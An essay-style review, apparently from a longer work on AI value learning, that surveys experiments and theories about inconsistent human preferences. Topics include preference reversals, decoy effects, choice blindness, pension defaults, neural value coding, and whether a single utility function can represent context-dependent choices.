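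Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it downwards to allow for the odds and the possible loss. In their view, people don't adjust enough for long shots, which need much more adjustment than safe bets. In the first experiment, students named the least they would accept for a bet, and for long shots they asked for an average of $3.56 more than the expected value. The value people put on the bets also depended on which kind of price they were asked for. When 66 students in a second experiment named the most they would pay for a bet, their prices for long shots were close to the expected value. Reversals were less common, though still more frequent in the predicted direction than in the opposite one.

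In the third experiment, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Each made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of his earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so some of the time. The experimenters then interviewed 11 of the men and tried to talk them out of reversing. If persuasion failed, they described a "money pump". Someone who prefers the safe bet, but values the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4, should be willing to buy the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for $4. They would then have lost $3 and own no bet, and the experimenter could start again.

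Six of the men changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. The last two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. One man explained that he assessed the long shot differently when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

The reversals also appeared outside the laboratory. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among customers at a Las Vegas casino, who were used to gambling, with both favourable and unfavourable bets.

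Economists had good reason to be suspicious, since much of their theory assumes that one set of preferences determines both choices and prices. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) said they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They listed 13 ways the result might be an artefact. For example, the stakes might have been too low for people to think hard, or people might have been indifferent between the bets, bargained when they named a price, or behaved oddly because they knew psychologists were running the experiment. They designed the experiments to avoid these problems, but the reversals remained and were, if anything, more common when participants played for real money.

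Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, later compared several possible explanations and concluded that preference reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots. In their account, people give the prize more weight when naming a price because both are amounts of money. This is close to the original explanation, and it attributes the inconsistency to how people turn a preference into an answer. A learner that corrects for this by discounting the prices people put on long shots has already assumed that the choices are right and the prices wrong.

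### Adding an option that nobody wants

Suppose a shop sells one beer for $1.80, with a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another for $2.60, with a rating of 70. Some people will prefer the cheaper beer and others the better one. The shop then adds a third beer, also at $1.80 but rated 40. It is worse than the first beer and no cheaper, so it shouldn't affect anybody's decision. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that options like this, now known as decoys, make people more likely to choose the option that is clearly better than the decoy.

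Huber and his co-authors gave 153 business students choices among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each with two numerical features. Only about 2 per cent of choices went to a decoy, but adding one raised the share of the option it resembled by about 9 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. The average increase was 16 points for televisions but only 2 for lotteries. Most models of choice at the time ruled out any such increase, because in them a new option could only take customers away from existing ones.

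The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the choices without the decoys, and 109 of their answers switched between the two original options. In 69 of these cases, the student had chosen the option the decoy was meant to help when the decoy was present, and in the other 40 the switch went the other way. The decoy therefore raised that option's share by only 3 points, from 53 to 56 per cent. Huber and colleagues suspected that some students had repeated what they remembered choosing. The 40 opposite switches also show how much people's answers vary for no reason the experimenters could identify.

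Dozens of later studies found decoy effects, and the effect became a favourite in marketing courses. But nearly all of these studies used tables of numbers like the one for beer. People who buy a television usually look at the picture. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies to see whether decoys work when people can see, taste or touch what they are choosing. The results depended almost entirely on how the options appeared:

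| How participants learned about the options | Tests | Significant decoy effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers, plus a picture or a verbal description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one feature seen, tasted, touched or put into words without a number | 27 | 0 |

In one study, 507 people chose between a 73 per cent chance of $197 and a 28 per cent chance of $516. Adding a decoy, a slightly worse version of the riskier gamble, doubled that gamble's share from 14 to 28 per cent when the chances appeared as numbers. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24 to 26 per cent. Sometimes a decoy even seemed to make the option it resembled less popular. Among people who tasted soft drinks, 39 per cent chose the grape drink when a watered-down version was also on offer, compared with 53 per cent when it was not, although this difference narrowly missed the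 usual threshold for significance. Frederick and colleagues also tried to repeat five published studies that had found decoy effects with more realistic products, and failed each time.

Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, agree that the effect is robust with numbers, but argue that pictures don't always prevent it. They think it matters whether a picture shows a quantity, such as size, or a quality that is hard to put on a scale.

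The café customer who switches to a medium when a large appears on the menu may therefore be less typical than textbooks suggest. The decoy effect is easy to reproduce in the format Huber and his co-authors used when they discovered it, but a value learner can't assume it will affect people in an ordinary shop.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

One way to resolve conflicting answers is to ask people why they chose as they did. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested how reliable such explanations are. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand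 over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter if we include those they said afterwards they had suspected. When they missed a swap, participants explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, with about as much detail, emotion and confidence as when they explained their real choices. Some of their reasons could apply only to the wrong photograph, such as a fondness for earrings when the woman they had picked wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall named this choice blindness.

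The same researchers later set up a stall in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled their choice again. When the researchers secretly gave them the other one instead, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the time overall, and no more than half the time even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. Researchers have since found choice blindness in political and moral opinions, and among people who rate answers for AI training.

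These results support Alexander's suspicion that people partly infer their opinions from what they seem to have done. They don't show that the first choice was arbitrary. A person can have a real but slight preference for one face, forget which face it was a few seconds later, and trust the experimenter. The stakes were also tiny, and few people would miss a swap in a choice as important as a spouse. But participants explained the wrong photograph as easily as the right one, so their explanations are poor evidence of why they made the original choice. An AI that asks people for their reasons to settle conflicts between their choices may learn little from the answers, even when they are fluent.

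### Pensions by default

Most of these experiments involved small or imaginary stakes, but Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a decision that affects people's income for decades. Before April 1998, new employees at a large US company had to sign up for its pension plan. The company then began to enrol them automatically, with 3 per cent of their pay going into a low-risk fund. Employees could opt out or change these settings at any time, and the plan's terms stayed the same.

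When Madrian and Shea examined the records, 86 per cent of employees hired under the new system were in the plan, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before it began, even though the earlier group had had longer to join. Many of the new members also kept both the 3 per cent rate and the default fund, a combination hardly anyone had picked when they had to choose for themselves. Someone inferring preferences from these records would conclude that people hired in March 1998 wanted quite different things from people hired in May.

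Other companies have seen similar jumps in membership, but the effect on savings shrinks over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine pension plans for longer and took account of job changes. Employees change jobs often, and many withdraw their savings when they do. Over the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6 per cent of income, much less than the early jump in membership would lead one to expect. Choi and Laibson had helped to establish the importance of defaults in earlier studies.

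A default also isolates the effect of context less cleanly than the wording of the disease problem does. Opting out takes time and effort, so how much work it takes to join the plan or stay out of it depends on the system. A new employee may also take the 3 per cent rate as advice from the company. Madrian and Shea considered this explanation, which is why their title includes the word "suggestion".

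### Preferences built on the spot or found with practice

In a 1995 article called *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no finished ranking of their options before an experimenter asks about them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, summarise his view as saying that people build a preference when they need one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Naming a price draws attention to money, and a question about deaths draws attention to deaths, so the person arrives at different preferences. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated this view with the third umpire in an old baseball joke, who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". The first umpire calls them as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are.

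Charles Plott, an economist who had earlier tried to eliminate preference reversals, proposed an alternative in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people do have stable preferences but need experience to discover them. In an unfamiliar task, they act on impulse. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices become more consistent and begin to reflect what they want. Laboratory studies that ask each person one unfamiliar question would then capture only the first, impulsive stage.

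Some of the evidence favours Plott. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied bets like Lichtenstein and Slovic's in markets and in individual decisions, and varied the incentives, repetition and feedback. Collins and James (2015) note that Grether and Cox made reversals less frequent, which Grether and Plott's changes had not done. In repeated auctions, people tend to show the usual reversals in the opening rounds and much weaker ones by the end. The six men who changed their answers after a little persuasion also behaved as Plott would expect, since they seem to have recognised a mistake when someone pointed it out.

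But consistency after practice doesn't prove that people have discovered preferences they already had. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids in repeated auctions moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds (*Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, 2003). Someone who learns that long shots usually sell for $4 may stop asking for $7 without learning anything about how much they like long shots. If the market had settled on a different price, they might have become equally consistent around that one. To support Plott's view, an experiment would have to give people different kinds of practice and show that they end up with the same preferences.

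People also get no practice at many of the questions that matter most to ambitious value learning. They buy coffee hundreds of times and can learn which size suits them, but nobody gets 20 trial runs at choosing a career or at weighing a certain rescue against a gamble with 600 lives. Plott's and Slovic's hypotheses can both be right about the same person, because Plott's is most plausible for choices that people repeat and whose results they experience, and Slovic's is most plausible for unfamiliar choices that involve conflicting values.

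A person may also have no view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times had little to do with each other. Many seemed to answer to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for preferences that stay the same over time and under equivalent wordings, fit with the person's related attitudes, and predict what the person does. They treat these as matters of degree. Even a preference someone constructs on the spot carries some information, because it reflects what that person considers important once a subject has come up.

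### Sensible answers to different questions

So far the experimenters have decided which situations count as the same. Participants may disagree, and some answers that look inconsistent may be reasonable responses to a difference the experimenters overlooked.

In the disease problem, for example, "200 people will be saved" can mean in everyday speech that at least 200 will be, which makes programme A better than the gamble, B. "400 people will die" can likewise mean that at least 400 will, which makes programme C worse than the gamble, D. Someone who reads the numbers this way can consistently prefer A to B and D to C. David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people do read the numbers as minimums, and that the framing effect vanished in his experiments when the question said "exactly 200". Fisher (2020), in *Equivalence in risky-choice framing*, ran two experiments, with 305 and 308 people,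 to test whether the classic effect depends on such differences in meaning.

Different readings of the same words probably explain part of the shift from 72 to 22 per cent, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Readers of the original story were asked to treat the scientists' estimates as exact. A complete description also removes the ambiguity, because if at least 200 of the 600 people live and at least 400 die, then exactly 200 live. DeKay still found an effect of wording with complete descriptions.

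The list of options can carry information too. A shopper who knows little about beer might assume that a shop only stocks what some people want to buy. Huber and his co-authors suggested that participants may at first have taken the decoy for a popular product and given more weight to beers like it. Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, developed this kind of idea into a general model, in which people never calculate the value of an option. They remember which options were acceptable in which past situations, and use the current list to judge which of those situations they are in now. If the options in question appeared equally often in all the remembered situations, the model reduces to

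desirability of x = sum over past situations c of P(x was acceptable in c) × P(c is relevant, given the current list)

An example with invented numbers shows how this works for the café customer. In cafés with two sizes, the customer has found a small coffee acceptable 80 per cent of the time and a medium 40 per cent. In cafés with three sizes, where the small tends to be tiny, the figures are 30 and 70 per cent. A menu with two sizes reminds the customer mostly of two-size cafés, which get a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the others. The small then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 and the medium 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46, so the customer orders a small. A menu with three sizes reverses the weights, and the scores become 0.40 for the small and 0.64 for the medium. The customer reasons just as sensibly from experience in this case, but orders a medium.

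Srivastava and Schrater show that their model can reproduce all the major kinds of context effect. This means that such effects don't have to be irrational, but it doesn't show that people actually reason this way. Frederick's results are hard to explain by what people infer from a list of options, since a shopper could learn as much from a disappointing picture on a cheap television as from a low rating. Preference reversals are even harder to explain as inference, because the experimenters stated every probability and payoff, and nothing about a bet changes between choosing it and pricing it. Lichtenstein and Slovic defended their participants differently, arguing that a rough method of pricing saves effort and usually gives reasonable results when nobody is trying to exploit it.

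For a value learner, it matters whether the menu informed the customer or changed what the customer wants, because adding the customer's beliefs about cup sizes will explain the switch only in the first case. The orders alone don't distinguish these cases, but showing the customer the cups beforehand might.

### When an experiment can identify the mistake

In one case, Tversky and Kahneman did find an answer that almost anyone would call wrong. They asked 150 people to make two decisions at once:

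1. Choose between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000.
2. Choose between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

The most popular combination was A with D, which 73 per cent of people chose. Only 3 per cent chose B with C. But adding up the amounts gives the following:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A with D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
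| B with C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

B with C is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined amounts to another 86 people, all of them chose B with C. An AI acting for the first group could safely overrule them, assuming only that they prefer more money to less.

The disease problem can't be resolved this way. Adding up the numbers shows only that the two versions describe the same programmes, and students still have to decide between a certain rescue and a gamble. Some will keep the answer they gave when thinking about survivors, and others the one they gave when thinking about deaths. A student who chose A and would also have chosen D has to give up one answer, but neither percentage, 72 or 22, shows which.

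## Brain studies and theories of how options are valued

The answers to the disease problem don't show which of two conflicting choices a value learner should keep, but brain data might. If neurons held a stable value for each outcome, and the wording of the question distorted only the answer, a value learner could try to recover that value. Luke Muehlhauser, who had asked in what sense people want states of affairs, thought neuroscience made such stable values less likely. He took the argument from Paul Glimcher's 2010 book on neuroeconomics, the field that looks for economists' quantities, such as utility, in the activity of brain cells.

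### Blue jeans in sunlight

Glimcher's argument starts with the eye. Imagine sitting in a windowless room with Mark, who is wearing blue jeans, and then going outside with him.

1. Indoors, about 10¹⁷ photons, or particles of light, come from each square centimetre of the jeans every second.
2. In bright sun the number rises to about 10²³, a million times as many.
3. A minute later, the jeans look just as they did indoors.
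4. They look the same because the retina computes an average of the local light intensity and uses it as a reference point. Its light-sensitive cells signal only how far the light differs from that average.
5. The rest of the nervous system therefore never receives the absolute intensity, and no later processing can restore it.

Other senses work in a similar way. People feel their clothes when they put them on but soon stop noticing them. How salty food tastes depends on how much sodium is already in the blood. Glimcher concludes that the nervous system does not encode the objective value of the things people consume anywhere. Muehlhauser adds that neurons in two brain areas involved in choice, the parietal and orbitofrontal cortex, also encode value relative to a reference point. If the brain measures everything from a changing baseline, it is hard to see how it could attach a fixed value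 to a state of the world.

### What vision gets right

A commenter found vision an odd example because it seems to do exactly the right thing. The brightness of the sun has nothing to do with the colour of Mark's jeans, and discarding it lets people see the colour as constant. In the disease problem, the wording corresponds to the lighting and the number of survivors to the colour, but people fail to discard the wording. The commenter suggested that there was strong selection pressure to get vision right, but no comparable pressure to get abstract values right.

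This is the most serious objection to Muehlhauser's argument, because it uses his own example against him. A system can code everything relative to a baseline in order to track something that doesn't change.

Another commenter pointed out that people value many things they can't sense directly, such as having $2 million in the bank rather than $2. Muehlhauser agreed and thought this was the puzzle, since it is unclear how people can value something if their brains don't encode a value for it. In reply to someone else, he imagined a patient with a disorder that a 140-volt shock would cure. The patient couldn't sense voltage, so the mechanism Muehlhauser had described couldn't attach a value to 140 volts, but the patient could read a dial and want it to show 140. Muehlhauser accepted that his point concerned one particular mechanism, and reworded his post to say that the finding constrains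 theories of human values.

### Rescaling inside the brain

The information the retina discards is therefore weak evidence about what people want. Rescaling in the neurons that encode value matters more, but Muehlhauser gave two different accounts of it. His earlier 2011 post *The Neuroscience of Desire* reported that the brain areas that value options encode absolute values, and that only the areas that make the final choice rescale them. A few months later, he described orbitofrontal neurons as reference-dependent too.

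Both accounts are partly right, because a value can be relative to the other options available now or to what has been available recently. In *Reward-value based gain control*, Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011) found that in the parietal cortex of monkeys, a neuron's response to one option depends on the value of the others. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026), orbitofrontal neurons instead encode an option in the same way whatever the alternatives are, which helps to keep choices consistent. But they do adapt to the range of amounts that an animal has recently been offered. For example, a neuron that responds to juice will fire less for two drops in a session with offers of up to ten drops than in one with offers of up to five.

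Range adaptation could seriously distort choices. Suppose a monkey treats one drop of juice A as worth 2.5 drops of juice B when offers of B go up to 5 drops. An experimenter then raises the maximum to 10 drops. Once the neurons have adapted, they respond to 5 drops of B as they used to respond to 2.5. If the brain simply compared firing rates, the monkey would now want 5 drops of B for one drop of A, and an experimenter could produce any preference by changing the range.

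*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction in 220 sessions, halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. If the monkeys had chosen by comparing raw firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices would have changed by a factor of 2. The actual factor averaged 1.006, so their preferences hardly changed. Rustichini and colleagues infer that a later stage in the brain corrects for the adaptation, perhaps by adjusting the strength of connections between neurons, though they didn't test how.

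They also explain why a brain would rescale values and then undo the effect. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and spreading that range over the amounts on offer makes them easier to tell apart. The monkeys lost only about 5 per cent of the difference in value between perfect and random choices. The researchers estimate that they would have lost 55 per cent if their choices had been a tenth as sensitive to differences in value. The code is relative but the preference for juice is stable, which is close to the commenter's point about vision. Rustichini and colleagues speculate that framing effects might arise when the correction lags behind the adaptation.

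### Gambles that look worse in good company

The correction doesn't always seem to work in people. Brochard and Daunizeau (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, reanalysed brain scans and choices from two groups of 54 people. Each person accepted or rejected 256 gambles with even odds of winning one amount and losing another. Possible losses ran from $5 to $20 in both groups, but possible gains ran from $5 to $20 in one group and from $10 to $40 in the other. Nobody learned the result of any gamble until the end, so earlier wins or losses couldn't have affected the choices.

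Of the gambles whose expected values both groups encountered, people used to the smaller gains accepted 54 per cent and people used to the larger gains accepted 41 per cent. The first group gave gains and losses almost equal weight, whereas the second weighed losses about 1.5 times as heavily as gains. A typical member of the first group would therefore accept a gamble with even odds of winning $16 or losing $12, and a typical member of the second would refuse it.

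The two groups started out equally averse to losses but differed after 32 gambles, which suggests that experience caused the difference, although a direct test of whether the gap grew over time found no significant effect. Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex also varied more with the size of the gain in the group with the narrower range, as range adaptation predicts. An earlier imaging study, *Neural processes mediating contextual influences on human choice behaviour* (2016), linked adaptation in the brain to choice more directly by finding that people whose midbrain responses adapted more to context also changed their choices more.

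Brochard and Daunizeau suggest that orbitofrontal neurons build an option's value from separate signals about gains and losses, rather than receiving a finished value. When these neurons adapt to a wide range of gains, each extra dollar of gain counts for less, which changes the balance between gains and losses. The researchers compared an artificial neural network that adapts in this way with one that doesn't. Only the adapting network, when fitted to one group of participants, correctly predicted how the other group's choices would differ. However, both networks matched the brain scans about equally well, so most of the support for the mechanism comes from behaviour.

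### Two formulas and a simpler explanation

Researchers also disagree about how the rescaling works. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, compared two rules for turning a reward R into a subjective value:

- Range normalisation: (R − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)
- Divisive normalisation: R / (sum of all the rewards on offer)

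The rules give different results for an option that pays 50 points on average, depending on what else is available:

| Other options available | Value under range normalisation | Value under divisive normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 14 and 32 points | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 14 and 86 points | 0.50 | 0.33 |

In the first of eight experiments, which involved 500 people in total, 50 participants learned about ten symbols by choosing among them in fixed sets of two or three, for real money. They then chose between symbols from different sets. Divisive normalisation predicts that people would choose the best symbols from the sets of three less often than the best from the pairs, but they chose them at least as often. They were also less likely to choose the 50-point symbol that had appeared alongside an 86-point one than a 50-point symbol that had been the best in its set.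 Range normalisation predicts this, but it doesn't fully explain people's choices. It gives the best symbol in every set a value of 1, yet people still preferred 86-point symbols to 50-point ones.

In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) argue that such results can be explained without rescaling. In their account, people learn from rewards and also tend to repeat what they have often done before. They ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed data from 350 others, including participants in experiments by Bavard and Palminteri.

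In one set of tasks, participants learned about two options that paid out equally often. For most participants, both options paid about 70 per cent of the time, and the first was paired with an alternative that paid 50 per cent of the time, the second with one that paid 20 per cent. When participants later chose between the two good options, 73 per cent picked the second. A rescaling theory would say that the second option seemed better because its alternative was poorer. But the second option was also easier to identify as the better of its pair, so people had chosen it more often. In another task, the experimenters showed the first pair 50 times and the second 30 times, and the share who picked the second option fell to 29 per cent. They had also made the second pair's alternative less poor, which may account for some of the drop but can't easily explain why most people now preferred the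 first option.

People also gave higher ratings to the options they had chosen more often. Repetition may therefore affect both what people choose and how much they think an option is worth, so asking them to rate the options wouldn't necessarily remove the bias.

Researchers still disagree about even the direction of some context effects. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (2025), people gave lower value estimates for two good options when a third, inferior option was worth more. But *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) reports little consensus on whether a third option makes people better or worse at choosing between the other two. So a value learner can't yet use a formula from neuroscience to remove the effects of context from people's choices.

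### Three ways of valuing an option

People might also contradict themselves because the brain values the same option in several ways at once. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Muehlhauser summarised a theory from a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, according to which three systems contribute to choices:

- The model-based system learns how the world works, looks ahead through the possible results of each action, and picks the action that leads to the best one.
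- The model-free system stores how well each action has turned out in the past and repeats what worked, without representing the outcome itself.
- The Pavlovian system produces built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from danger.

Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever to get cheese, and someone then poisons the cheese. If the animal knows this, its model-based system will weigh against pressing the lever. The model-free system has stored only that pressing the lever is good, without linking that value to cheese, so it continues to favour pressing. The Pavlovian system can fail even more simply. Dayan cites an experiment in which food moved away from animals when they approached it and came closer when they retreated, yet the animals couldn't help approaching.

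The blue-minimising robot makes similar mistakes. It fires at the hologram even after its side module has learned how projectors work, much as the model-free system presses the lever for poisoned cheese. When someone fits the inverting lens, the robot keeps responding in a way that no longer suits its surroundings, like the animals chasing their food. Unlike the robot, which never learns from what its laser does, the model-free system will eventually lower the value it has stored for the lever after bad results.

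Looking ahead takes so much computation that no animal could do it for every choice, which would explain why brains also use methods that need less of it. Dayan adds that the three systems could make conflicting choices even if they all served a single utility function. Inconsistent behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a person has inconsistent aims.

### A hidden utility function

Muehlhauser saw some hope in this theory, because if the model-based system contains something like a utility function, people might have one after all, hidden by the other systems' influence on their behaviour. He thought that on reflection he might accept the model-based system's valuations as his own values and dismiss the other two systems as crude shortcuts. This could help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more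 and had thought further. Muehlhauser stressed that nobody yet knew how the three systems combine, or whether the model-based one has a coherent utility function.

Yudkowsky was suspicious because keeping only the coherent part would make the problem much easier. He expected someone to announce, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

Several commenters gave reasons to take this worry seriously. One asked where the model-based system gets its ultimate goals. A planner can work out how to reach an outcome, but something has to make the outcome worth reaching, and a later commenter suggested that only the Pavlovian system does this. Another pointed out that natural selection acted on the combined output of all three systems. Suppose something deserves a value of 20, and one of the simpler systems has always supplied 15 of it. The model-based system would then need to supply only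 the other 5, and an AI that used only that system's values would badly undervalue it.

Moral restraint might be a case of this kind. One commenter reported that the calculating part of their mind had no objection to killing a million people to save a million and ten, and that they were stopped by what felt like an impulse to avoid something unpleasant. As the commenter acknowledged, this is weak evidence because it relies on introspection, but it is easy to see why someone wouldn't want an AI to dismiss that impulse as a mere shortcut.

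Other commenters doubted that the three systems are separate enough to extract one of them. A plan may include a step that the person doesn't understand but that worked last time, and a plan achieves little unless thinking about it also makes the person want to act. One reader found that the parts of Dayan's chapter available online inferred the three systems mostly from behaviour, with little direct evidence from the brain. Muehlhauser replied that the full chapter contained some brain evidence.

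More recent recordings from monkeys are also mixed on whether the brain computes a single value for each option. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, tested an assumption behind expected utility, the continuity axiom, under which if someone ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst will be exactly as good as the middle one. The choices of two macaques fitted this axiom, and neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded equally to options the animals liked equally. But Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found that orbitofrontal neurons encoded whichever feature of an option a monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other features. If people's brains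 work like this, what they look at could affect which option seems better.

### From firing rates to values

If neuroscientists settled all these disputes and could trace every choice to its cause, they could tell a value learner which choices came from foresight, habit or a recently adapted scale. They could also predict what the same person would choose in other circumstances. This would help to separate explanations that can't be distinguished from choices alone.

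Even a perfect brain scan wouldn't tell the learner which choices to respect. A commenter on one of Muehlhauser's posts objected to calling a pattern of neural firing "value", since a person might want to change it or get rid of it, like pain. Muehlhauser replied that he was using the word as neuroscientists do, to describe what drives behaviour, and was leaving the question of what people should do for later. A perfect scan might explain why one person weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains and another weighs them equally, but it couldn't show that either weight is a malfunction.

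Knowing the mechanism helps more when the person's aim is already clear. In one task by Wagner and colleagues, participants chose between two options that paid the same amount, one 60 per cent of the time and the other 76 per cent. The experimenters had arranged the early results to make the better option harder to spot, so people had chosen it less often during training, and half of the 30 participants then picked the worse one. If we assume they wanted the money, we can treat this as a mistake and blame habit. Habit may also partly explain why someone has had lunch with the same old friend every Sunday for thirty years, but few people would want an AI to correct that.

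## When one utility function can represent context-dependent choices

Decision theorists usually ask whether one fixed utility function could account for all of a person's choices, rather than what caused them. A full record of what the person picked from each set of options is enough to answer this once we've decided which options count as the same, but the record doesn't settle that decision.

### What a single ranking requires

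With a short list of options and no risk, a utility function needs only a ranking. The lowest-ranked option can have a utility of 1, the next 2, and so on. Preferences over gambles must meet further conditions, such as the continuity axiom that Grabenhorst and colleagues tested in monkeys.

The ranking has to be transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must also prefer tea to juice. It also has to be complete, meaning it covers every pair of options. Many philosophers think a rational person may have no view about some pairs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Most decision theorists require only that the person could fill in the gaps without breaking the other conditions.

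A ranking also restricts choices from longer menus, and the economist Amartya Sen stated two rules for this. Under the first, alpha, an option that someone chooses from a menu must remain an acceptable choice when other options are removed. Under the second, beta, if someone would be equally happy to choose either of two options from a menu, adding other options can't leave only one of them acceptable. Gray's teaching slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, give the theorem that choices obey both rules if and only if they reveal a single underlying preference relation.

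Three options are enough to break the first rule. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss Sen's example of a person who makes these choices:

- From x and y, the person picks x.
- From x, y and z, the person picks y.

The first choice requires x to rank above y, and the second requires the opposite. The café customer who orders a small coffee until a large one is added to the menu shows the same pattern, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

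Even with only three options, A, B and C, a ranking rules out most possible patterns of choice. Someone who always picks exactly one option from each of the three pairs and from the full menu could respond in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways, and only six of these match a ranking. If the person's choices follow a ranking and we see them pick A over B and B over C, we can predict that they will pick A over C, and A from all three.

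### The last apple

In Sen's example, someone at a dinner table can take the last apple in the basket (y) or go without (x), and politely declines it. If the basket held a second apple (z), the same person would take y. This breaks the rule, but Sen saw nothing inconsistent in it. He doubted that anyone could judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser was trying to do.

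One way to make the ranking consistent is to describe the outcomes more fully. Taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else. The diner can then rank "an apple, with one left" above "no apple", and "no apple" above "the last apple", without contradiction. Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it, which is a general reason to expect such cases.

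Bossert and Suzumura keep the outcomes unchanged and represent etiquette separately, as a list of options that a person may not take from particular menus. The chosen option must be at least as good as every permitted option on the menu. On this account, the diner prefers an apple to nothing, but a rule forbids taking the last apple.

In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the longer menu changes what the guest believes about the house. The guest's preferences are consistent too if "tea at a house where people take cocaine" and "tea at an ordinary house" count as different outcomes. The café customer similarly infers from a large coffee that the small must be tiny.

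These explanations are useful to a value learner because they predict other choices. A diner who leaves the last apple out of politeness will probably leave the last slice of cake. In a scene from Gray's slides, a professor at a party asks for one of two mangos, sees an economist take the other, and quickly asks for an apple instead. The professor looks fickle unless the record of choices also includes how many of each fruit remained.

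### When any difference may count

The philosopher John Broome asked where this kind of redescription would end. His example, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines in detail, is a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences run in a circle, so no utility function fits them. Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. Splitting "home" into two outcomes gives a consistent ranking:

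home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering

But if we may treat "A, chosen from A and B" and "A, chosen from A, B and C" as different outcomes, a utility function can represent anyone's choices. There are 24 possible patterns of choice among three options, and each can be represented by a function that assigns 1 to whatever the person picked from each menu and 0 to everything else. We could then predict nothing from seeing the person pick A over B and B over C, because the choice between A and C would involve new outcomes with their own utilities. Broome called this the emptiness problem.

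This method also gives the blue-minimising robot a utility function, but it does so by the overfitting Alexander objected to, and the function predicts nothing about a new setting. Bossert and Suzumura's approach carries the same risk, since a list of rules that forbids everything except what the person did will also fit any behaviour. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on the list, though they say they don't recommend arbitrary lists.

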